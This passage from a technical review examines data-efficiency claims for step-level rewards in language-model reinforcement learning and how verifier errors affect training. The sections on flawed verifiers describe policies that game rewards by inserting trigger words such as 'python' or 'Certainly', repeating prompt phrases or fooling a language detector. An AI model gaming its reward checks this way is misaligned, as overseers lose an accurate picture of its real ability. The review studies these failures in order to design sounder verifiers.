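- ReasonRAG's training questions came from the same collections as three of the five benchmarks (PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA). Search-R1's training questions included only one of these collections, HotpotQA.
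- The search components were different, E5 for Search-R1's training and BGE for ReasonRAG.

Such differences can easily shift scores by more than 1.6 points. Jin and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1 on the same questions with the same reward, changing only the algorithm and the starting model. On ReasonRAG's five benchmarks, the four versions' published scores average 29.9%, 33.9%, 34.4% and 38.0%. The best version, which used PPO and started from the model without instruction tuning, is well ahead of ReasonRAG. The version that used GRPO and ReasonRAG's own starting model ties with ReasonRAG. The scores come from two papers with different search components, so they don't establish that Search-R1 is better, but they make it hard to attribute a 1.6-point lead to the step reward.

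Even the baseline's score is uncertain. The Search-R1 figures in the ReasonRAG comparison match one of the four published versions on four benchmarks. On the fifth, Bamboogle, the comparison lists 32.0%, while Jin and colleagues reported 36.8%. The difference is only six of Bamboogle's 125 questions, but it is enough to raise Search-R1's average from 32.8% to 33.9%.

### The same model with different training

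Zhang and colleagues ran a better test on ReasonRAG itself, changing the training but keeping the starting model and search procedure the same.

| Training | Questions | Exact answers | Partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0% | 32.8 |
| Imitation of the better step in each pair | about 5,000 | 23.9% | 32.0 |
| Outcome reward | about 5,000 | 21.3% | 28.9 |
| Outcome reward | about 10,000 | 32.0% | 39.9 |
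| Step-level pairs | about 5,000 | 34.5% | 42.3 |

With 10,000 questions, the outcome reward came within a point of the score reported for Search-R1 with 90,000. Most of the eighteenfold difference in the headline is therefore not due to step rewards, because Search-R1 had far more questions than it needed to reach that score. The experiment does support a saving of at least a factor of two, since the step-level pairs beat an outcome reward that had twice as many questions.

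Even the factor of two is uncertain. Training on 5,000 questions with the outcome reward left the model worse than no training, and its accuracy on PopQA fell from 35.6% to 23.0%. The run seems to have gone wrong or stopped early. If both outcome-reward runs made the same number of passes over their questions, the smaller run also had half as many updates, and more updates on the same 5,000 questions might have closed much of the gap.

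ReasonRAG gained 12.5 points by learning to prefer GPT-4o's better steps over worse ones, while imitating the better steps gained 1.9. The rejected steps evidently provided much of the information. But ReasonRAG still needed a stronger model, GPT-4o, to write both steps in every pair, with a judge that knew the answers.

### What PRIME's 10% counts

PRIME, the method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), requires no step labels. It uses the implicit reward, which learns from checked final answers and gives each token a score. After the policy generates each batch of rollouts, a program checks the answers and the reward model trains on the results. The policy then trains on the token scores and the outcome reward together.

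The reward model also needs no initial training data of its own. Cui and colleagues started it as a copy of the policy, which worked better than starting with a reward model trained on 500,000 extra solutions. They suggest that training a reward model only on the policy's own rollouts reduces the mismatch between its training data and the text it scores.

The claim of 10% compares their finished model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which the Qwen team had built from the same pre-trained model.

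| Data | PRIME model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | PRIME's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 230,000 | 2.5 million | 9% |
| Examples for a separate reward model | 0 | 618,000 | 0% |
| Reinforcement-learning problems | 150,000 | 66,000 | 227% |
| Rollouts for one pass over the problems | 600,000 | 2.1 million | 28% |

The 10% figure fits the demonstrations but not the reinforcement-learning problems. PRIME used more than twice as many of those as the Qwen team, though with fewer rollouts for each. Its 230,000 demonstrations are also a large number by the standards of this debate, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model ten times the size of the policy, wrote their solutions.

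On five mathematics benchmarks, the PRIME model averaged 48.9% and Qwen's model 43.8%. The PRIME model scored higher on four and 0.6 points lower on MATH-500. The step reward's contribution is the difference between the PRIME model's scores and those of a model trained the same way without the step reward. The next table's average also includes two programming benchmarks, which favours PRIME because Qwen's model specialises in mathematics.

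| Model | Updates | Five mathematics benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 0 | 32.4% | 28.8% |
| Outcome reward only | 240 | 42.4% | 36.9% |
| PRIME | 240 | 45.7% | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 592 | 48.9% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | – | 43.8% | 34.6% |

With the outcome reward alone, the model came within 1.4 points of Qwen's in mathematics and passed it on the wider average. It used the same 230,000 demonstrations, so most of the saving on demonstrations did not require a step reward. Compared with the outcome reward alone, PRIME added about four points to the wider average after 240 updates. When Cui and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO instead of RLOO, the closely related algorithm they preferred, the gain was 1.7 points.

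PRIME did need fewer updates, reaching the outcome-only run's final training reward in 40% as many. At 256 problems and 1,024 rollouts per update, that is about 25,000 problems instead of 61,000, and about 98,000 rollouts instead of 246,000. Its advantage is less clear in test accuracy, which averaged 36.8% after 80 updates, 36.5% after 160 and 41.0% after 240. At 160 updates, PRIME was still slightly below the outcome-only run's final score, so the size of its lead depends a good deal on when one measures.

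The demonstrations may not have been necessary for PRIME. Cui and colleagues also applied it directly to the pre-trained model. This version improved faster than the one that had imitated 230,000 solutions, and it passed Qwen's model in mathematics within 32 updates, or about 33,000 rollouts. It stopped improving after roughly 50 updates, possibly because its responses had become too similar.

This is the closest any of these projects comes to showing that a step reward can replace demonstrations. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero had already been trained without demonstrations, using only an outcome reward. Cui and colleagues don't compare their run with an outcome-only run from the same pre-trained model, so the step reward may have made little difference.

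### Reinforcement learning on one problem

A small data set is not evidence of a good reward, because even the ordinary outcome reward can work with a single training problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, kept the outcome reward fixed and cut the number of problems from thousands to one. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The single problem in the first column differs from the one in the other two.

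| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% | 22.4% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 40.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 41.3% | 21.0% |
| 1,209 | 35.9% | 42.8% | 19.8% |
| 7,500 | 36.7% | not tested | not tested |

For the smallest Qwen model, one problem was practically as good as 7,500. For Llama, no amount of data helped much.

One of the two problems asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. Before any training, 57.8% of the model's answers were already 12.7, the correct value to one decimal place. The reference answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong and which the model gave 6.3% of the time. Training the model to answer 12.8 instead of 12.7 can't have taught it much mathematics.

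Wang and colleagues tested how much the answer mattered by replacing it. With the original answer, 12.8, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 74.8%. With 929725, which the model had essentially no chance of giving, it still rose to 64.4%. Every rollout then received the same outcome reward, which provided no signal and left mainly a standard extra term in the training formula that encourages varied output. So about 28 of the 39 points required no information about which answers were right. The reward mattered more on the harder AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 17.5% with the original answer but only to 9.6% with 929725.

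Much of the easy gain came from learning the answer format. The pre-trained model often failed to present its answer in the form the test expected, and almost any training fixed this. Wang and colleagues found that format accounted for a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full set of problems, so many other reinforcement-learning results for this model probably include gains from format too.

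Training on one problem also took many rollouts. Each update used 128 copies of the problem with eight rollouts each, and the best results came after nearly 2,000 updates, or about two million rollouts. By the end, the model's working for the training problem had become multilingual gibberish around a correct calculation, although its solutions to test problems remained readable and accurate. The researchers chose their best problems by first training on all 1,209 and looking for those on which accuracy varied most. This selection wasn't essential, since nearly every problem they tried raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about 30 points.

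If one problem can support nearly 2,000 useful updates, as in this experiment, a shortage of questions doesn't obviously explain why the outcome reward failed in ReasonRAG's run with 5,000 questions.

### A thousand demonstrations

Imitation can also work with little data. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 demonstrations and raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 16.5% to 57.1%. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same model on 1,000 demonstrations and reached 50.0% on the same test. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model began to end its reasoning too early raised this to 56.7%.

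Neither project used any reward. If 800 demonstrations are enough to get these results, a good step reward could save less data than a comparison with 100,000 or 2.5 million demonstrations suggests.

The small training sets were selected from much larger pools of problems. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that were too easy, using DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models to measure difficulty. Human experts and these models wrote the solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues had Google's Gemini write solutions to 59,029 problems before choosing 1,000. When they chose 1,000 at random or by a single criterion, accuracy on the AIME was about 30 points lower on average. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000.

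The style and thoroughness of the solutions mattered more than whether their answers were correct. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 collection were correct, which agrees with the earlier finding that demonstrations with wrong answers can still teach a model how to reason. In a test on 500 problems, Ye and colleagues found that well-organised solutions with frequent checks led to AIME scores about 15 points higher than bare lists of steps did. Training on 100,000 conventional solutions from NuminaMath, a popular collection, reduced the model's AIME score to 6.5%.

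The 817 demonstrations were enough largely because of the pre-trained model. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an earlier model of the same size, scored only 10.0% on AIME after training on the same demonstrations. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's better pre-training data, especially in mathematics and programming. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) similarly concludes from s1 that the ability to reason is already latent in the pre-trained weights.

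More demonstrations still help if they are good. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the AIME, and one trained on 17,000 scored 63.3%. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 demonstrations could ever match the larger set. The first thousand seem to produce most of the improvement, so a step reward that replaced only the remaining 799,000 would save the least valuable part of the data.

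### Random rewards

A meaningless reward can also raise a model's score, so a good score is not enough to show that the reward was good. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards.

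If a coin toss decides each reward, every rollout in a GRPO group has the same expected advantage. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so that expected advantage is zero, and right answers are as likely to be reinforced as wrong ones. Any systematic improvement must therefore come from the training procedure or the model.

Models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families improved little or got worse, and even the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. This points to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pre-training text. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that training with uninformative rewards switches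 the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Gupta and Joshi list two possible explanations and consider the question open. One is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update (clipping) favours whatever the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of computer code. The other is that the model is already strong. If most of a model's answers are right, a random reward has few wrong ones to reinforce. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination by noting that none of its training data sets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That rules out contamination for the problems used in reinforcement learning, but the pre-training text could still have contained the test problems.

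The best control so far comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, October 2026). It used newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and two saved versions of OLMo 2, whose training is public. One version was from the end of pre-training, and the other was from after a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen, task-focused text. Both versions then trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

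| Version that wrote the rollouts | Version that trained on them | Accuracy before | Mean gain, in points | Accuracy of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The problems were new, so contamination with the test answers can't be the whole explanation. The two learners had the same rollouts and rewards, so the difference between them has to come from the learners themselves. The best runs show very large gains, but they are the luckiest of 16, and identifying them requires a test with correct answers, so the mean gains are a fairer measure of what a random reward does.

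The questions hardly seem to matter either. Mao and colleagues replaced them with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. One version of the model rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

The effect of true rewards also depended on earlier training. Two versions of OLMo 2 both had 3.5% accuracy before reinforcement learning. With the same reward for correct answers, the best run from one version reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%. The second result alone might have made the reward seem unusually efficient.

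Gupta and Joshi warn that contamination threatens every result with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. PRIME's lead over Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the gains from one problem both come from models in that family, tested partly on those benchmarks. The comparison between PRIME and its own outcome-only run is safer because both runs started from the same model, though different rewards could still affect memorised answers differently. ReasonRAG started from a general Qwen model and searched for its answers, so the evidence about mathematics benchmarks doesn't apply to it directly.

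Measuring how much data a step reward saves would mean training the same model with a step reward and with an outcome reward, each on several numbers of problems, and comparing how much data each needs to reach the same score. Wang and colleagues varied the number of problems but used only outcome rewards. Mao and colleagues varied the reward and the model's earlier training but had no step reward. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but they tested two data sizes for the outcome reward and only one for the step-level pairs. On this evidence, a two- to threefold saving in problems or rollouts is plausible, but there is no good evidence for a tenfold or eighteenfold saving.

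### What each project saved and spent

Each project reduced its need for one kind of data by using more of another kind or by relying on existing data. The rollout counts for PRIME and for training on one problem are calculated from the reported batch sizes and numbers of updates.

| Project | Problems | Demonstrations | Step labels | Text generated for training | What it saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
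| ReasonRAG | 4,603, kept from 9,000 | none as such, but GPT-4o wrote every step | 13,289 pairs | GPT-4o's search trees, no policy rollouts | problems, compared with Search-R1 |
| Search-R1 | 90,000 | none | none | policy rollouts with live searches | demonstrations and step labels |
| PRIME | 150,000 | 230,000 | none | about 600,000 rollouts | demonstrations, compared with Qwen's model, and step labels |
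| PRIME without imitation, first 32 updates | about 8,000 | none | none | about 33,000 rollouts | demonstrations and step labels |
| Outcome reward on one problem | 1, chosen after a run on 1,209 | none | none | about 2 million rollouts | problems |
| LIMO | 817, from tens of millions | 817 | none | candidate solutions from several strong models | demonstrations |
| s1 | 1,000, from 59,029 | 1,000, from 59,029 | none | Gemini's 59,029 solutions | demonstrations |
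| Random rewards on OLMo 2 | new arithmetic problems, no answers needed for the reward | none | none | rollouts for 500 updates per run | reference answers |

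## How accurate a step reward must be

A judge that is right about 90% of steps sounds reliable. But if 90% of a policy's steps are correct, a judge that accepts every step is also right 90% of the time, and its verdicts contain no information. Reliability therefore takes two numbers. The true-positive rate is the share of correct steps or answers that a verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Youden's index, a measure from 1950, is the difference between them:

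$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. In figures that Gupta and Joshi collected for MATH-500, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

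Both rates depend on what counts as correct. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model that also judged the reasoning agreed with an automatic answer check on 85 to 90% of solutions. In some of the disagreements, the solution reached the right answer by reasoning the teacher rejected. These cases count as errors by the answer check only if the reward is supposed to measure reasoning.

### Why learning needs a J above zero

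Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what an unreliable verifier does to GRPO. Suppose the policy answers a problem wrongly with probability $p$, and the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. The average reward is then

$$q = \text{TPR}\,(1-p) + \text{FPR}\,p = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

A correct answer earns TPR on average, which is $Jp$ above this mean. A wrong answer earns FPR, which is $J(1-p)$ below it. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so in a large group the expected advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

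$$\frac{Jp + J(1-p)}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

If half the answers are wrong and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, correct answers get an average advantage of +0.61 and wrong ones −0.61. If the two acceptance rates trade places, so do the advantages, and training reinforces the mistakes. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate

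$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether mistakes become rarer or more common.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. They ran tests to determine whether each program was correct, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

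| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect. The model also predicts that, as long as J is positive, noise changes only the speed of learning and not the final result. The experiment can't confirm this, because every run stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy runs were still behind. The prediction also applies only to training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With this common penalty, the policy settles at a point that depends on J, and more training does not close the gap.

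The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ because J is divided by $\sigma$. At the starting accuracy, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 when the verifier's only errors are rejecting correct programs (false negatives) and 0.44 when its only errors are accepting wrong ones (false positives). Under the formula, early learning is therefore more than twice as fast with false negatives. Late in training, when wrong answers are rare, learning is faster with false positives.

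### From answers to steps

Rad and colleagues studied rewards for whole answers, so extending their result to steps is an inference. It is a natural one, because a policy choosing between next steps from the same point faces the same kind of comparison.

How much reliability a step judge needs depends on how the developer combines its verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct steps and 30% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.65 per step. If each step is rewarded separately, 0.65 is the relevant figure whatever the length of the solution. But a developer may accept a solution only if every step passes, which is what taking the minimum score amounts to when scores are yes or no. If errors are independent and every bad solution has exactly one wrong step, a flawless solution of $n$ steps passes with probability $0.95^n$ and a bad one with probability $0.30 \times 0.95^{n-1}$. The difference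 is

$$J_n = (0.95 - 0.30) \times 0.95^{\,n-1}$$

| Judge | J per step | J for 10 steps | J for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of correct steps, 30% of wrong ones | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Accepts 95% of correct steps, 10% of wrong ones | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Accepts 99% of correct steps, 30% of wrong ones | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

With 50 steps, the first judge accepts only 7.7% of flawless solutions and 2.4% of bad ones. J stays positive, so learning should still go in the right direction, but very slowly. Even if half the policy's solutions are flawless, the judge will reject all eight rollouts in about two thirds of groups, which then provide no signal. For long solutions under this rule, the best way to improve the judge is to make it reject fewer correct steps, since cutting the false-positive rate from 30% to 10% barely helps.

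Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge might make all its false rejections in the few solutions that use unfamiliar notation. In the extreme case, if it rejected every correct step in 5% of solutions and none in the rest, J for 50 steps would stay at about 0.65. The calculation shows how quickly small error rates can add up, but a developer would have to measure J for whole solutions to know whether they do.

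### Random errors

The formula for J assumes that errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the problem or the answer, such as a format or a word. A policy can't learn to cause random errors, but it may learn to write whatever triggers a systematic one. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

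Policies can learn even when many rewards are randomly wrong. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for a random share of the training questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of questions had reversed rewards (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning, so a positive J is evidently not enough for every model.

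Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result for every rollout in some groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training was within one point of the score without noise. It was about two points lower at 30%, and the loss was much larger at 40%. The validation set has only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the researchers don't claim a general tolerance threshold.

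Whole-group errors do little harm because reversing all the rewards in a group only changes the sign of its advantages. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected advantage is $(1 - 2\varepsilon)$ times the true one, so at 20% noise it keeps the correct sign and 60% of its size. Errors that affect rollouts separately can also change the ranking within a group. Plesner and colleagues got a best validation score of 0.90 without noise. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.89 with whole-group errors and 0.86 when they reversed the rewards of individual rollouts. Most of the comparisons between kinds of noise rest on only one or two runs. A step judge reads different text in each rollout, so its errors probably resemble the individual errors, which are more harmful.

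The experiment also introduced errors independently each time a problem came up, so a verdict reversed in one pass was usually correct in the next. A real verifier, by contrast, tends to repeat its mistakes.

### Wrong labels that match the model's mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors that repeat. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, so the model earned a reward whenever it repeated one of those mistakes.

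Shao and colleagues had found that a model trained on wrong answers scored less than five points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked that data set and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were correct, for example because a problem had several valid answers and the original data listed only one. After they removed these, a model trained only on wrong answers scored lower than one trained on correct answers by 9 points on MATH-500, 10 points on AIME problems, and 8.5 points on the AMC, an easier competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

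The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With half the labels wrong, methods designed to compensate for noisy rewards did no better than ordinary GRPO. Some of these methods assume that errors are random and that the developer can estimate their rate, but the errors here depended on the question.

Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries. Five models scored 5 to 12% lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

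Youden's index (J) explains these results poorly. If every reference answer is wrong, no correct answer can earn a reward, so J is zero or negative and accuracy should not improve. Yet the model trained with its own wrong answers as references did better than the untrained model on the first try, probably because it learned the answer format, though it did worse when both had several attempts. Using random numbers as reference answers gave a J closer to zero, because the model rarely produced the required number, but accuracy fell far below its starting point.

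### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with known flaws to see how each kind of error affects training. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could compute the right answers, so the researchers could reward the policy with a flawed verifier and still track the policy's true accuracy. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 updates. Each update used 64 problems, with four rollouts per problem. The table gives accuracy on new problems, which was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo before training.

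| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a fifth of correct answers, at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
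| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed it, because the policy could learn to avoid the format that the verifier rejected. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every response in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. Both then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer to a whole category of problems, the policy can't avoid the error or learn anything from those problems.

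With systematic false positives, accuracy stopped rising well below the level it reached with a perfect verifier. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the policy soon learned to give answers that were close but wrong. By about update 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all rollouts in a group earned the same reward and the policy had little left to learn from.

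The words "Certainly" and "python" had very different effects, even though the verifier treated them the same way. The policy put "Certainly" at the start and then solved the problem as usual. With "python", it wrote what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. Because it could not run the program, the number it gave was usually wrong.

At first, an ordinary attempt by Qwen succeeds about one time in five, while a response containing "python" always earns the reward. If a group of four has three failed ordinary attempts and one response containing "python", GRPO gives that response an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Once all the responses contain the word, they all earn the same reward, so the policy has no incentive to return to arithmetic.

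In the "python" run, the verifier accepted every correct answer, so its true-positive rate was 1 and J could not fall below zero, however common false positives became. If a verifier's errors are random, a J of zero or more should not make a policy worse. But accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6% in this run because the verifier's errors were concentrated on one kind of wrong answer.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

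A false-positive rate measured before training depends on what the policy writes at that point. To find out what else matters, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases that the untrained model already used. For each phrase, they calculated a conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the responses that contain it:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

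Here $S_t$ is the set of responses containing phrase $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that responses with the phrase are correct more often than those without it. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase the verifier always accepts | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
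|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Most answers were wrong at first, so a phrase's frequency was close to the verifier's initial false-positive rate. The first two phrases had almost the same frequency, but one led to a plateau and the other to collapse. "To the result" appears in ordinary working, as in "add 740.756 to the result", so a policy that uses it more often still does the sum. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, which the policy learned to repeat instead of answering.

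"Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage but was rarer. Correct answers earned rewards too, and they became common before the phrase could spread. In general, frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and rare ones faded away.

Another test shows more directly that a verifier with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. The researchers restricted the verifier that accepted approximate answers to accepting them on only one side of the correct value. This halved the range of false positives, which lowered the verifier's initial error rate. Yet both models ended up less accurate than with the original range, probably because the one-sided reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

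The same flaw can affect models differently. The trap had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model because it never wrote "python" during training. But this model could already produce nearly correct answers, and rewarding approximate answers mostly made it collapse instead of levelling off.

When the flawed verifier accepted "python" responses only half the time, the policy learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Using a perfect verifier for one update in ten largely fixed the runs that had plateaued, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one for every second update.

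The pattern was the same across three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the researchers chose the flaws themselves, used only one arithmetic task, and rewarded whole answers rather than individual steps. A step judge with a similar flaw could be more dangerous, because a policy can trigger the error at every step. Policies have already learned to exploit process reward models in training.

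### Accurate scores that barely vary

A reward model that gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts can fail even if it ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A model that scores good responses 0.51 and bad ones 0.49 is perfectly accurate by this definition, but the difference may be too small to teach a policy much.

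Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the expected true reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is over the responses that the initial policy is likely to produce. If the variance falls to an eighth, this lower bound on training time doubles. The accuracy of the reward model doesn't appear in the bound at all.

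To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model (the policy) to give better chat responses. A high-quality reward model stood in for human preferences and defined the true reward. They then trained the policy with five less accurate reward models, which ranked 59 to 66% of its response pairs correctly, and with an artificial one that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences between scores. On a common scale, the variance of the scores was between 0.31 and 0.63 for the five less accurate models and 0.11 for the perfectly accurate one. The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model.

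At first, training on an imperfect reward model worked even better than training on the true reward. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall, so accuracy matters more the longer training continues.

The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be poor for another. This agrees with Setlur and colleagues' finding on step rewards that a weak policy learns little from a very strong prover.

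The effect in the experiment with the perfectly accurate model would probably be weaker with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group. If a reward model compresses all its scores by the same factor, this division restores the differences. The experiment used RLOO, which does not rescale in this way.

But rescaling also magnifies meaningless differences. If four equally good steps score 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.92, GRPO treats the last one as clearly better than the others. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that variance helps only when it separates better responses from worse ones. In their example, a prompt asks for any winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One popular reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both won titles there that year. It scored Jack Sock, who did not win a title there that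 year, at −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

A policy can learn to exploit such score differences between equally good answers. The researchers prove that a reward model can rank every better response above every worse one and still score equally good responses differently. To fix this, they estimate how uncertain each score is and give the same reward to responses whose scores are too close to distinguish. In their tests on mathematics and instruction following, this method never did significantly worse than the original scores and often did much better.

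### What ProcessBench measures

The usual test of a step judge is ProcessBench, which measures how well it finds the first error in a solution. In the 2026 comparison by Fan and colleagues, o1-mini and the judge trained with TIPS both had F1 scores above 85.

ProcessBench results also give a rough idea of J for whole solutions. On the MATH part of the test, the Qwen team's reward model accepted 90.4% of flawless solutions and found the first error in 68.0% of flawed ones. It therefore accepted at most 32% of the flawed solutions, so its J was at least 0.58. The same calculation for the model trained on Math-Shepherd gives a minimum of only 0.17.

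The F1 score doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes more often. A judge that accepts 93% of flawless solutions and finds the first error in 70% of flawed ones gets an F1 of about 80, and so does a judge with the two rates reversed. The first judge may accept up to 30% of flawed solutions, and the second up to 7%. The experiments on exploitable errors suggest that the second is safer to train against, but the calculation for long solutions shows that its false rejections could make learning very slow.

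A test that ends at the first error also doesn't measure how a judge treats later steps, including those that correct the mistake. It measures how well a judge assesses whether steps are correct, so a high score doesn't show that the judge can recognise progress.

The largest omission is that a policy's solutions change during training, while ProcessBench solutions stay the same. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. These measurements did not come from reinforcement learning, but a policy that improves during training might expose a judge to the same shift.

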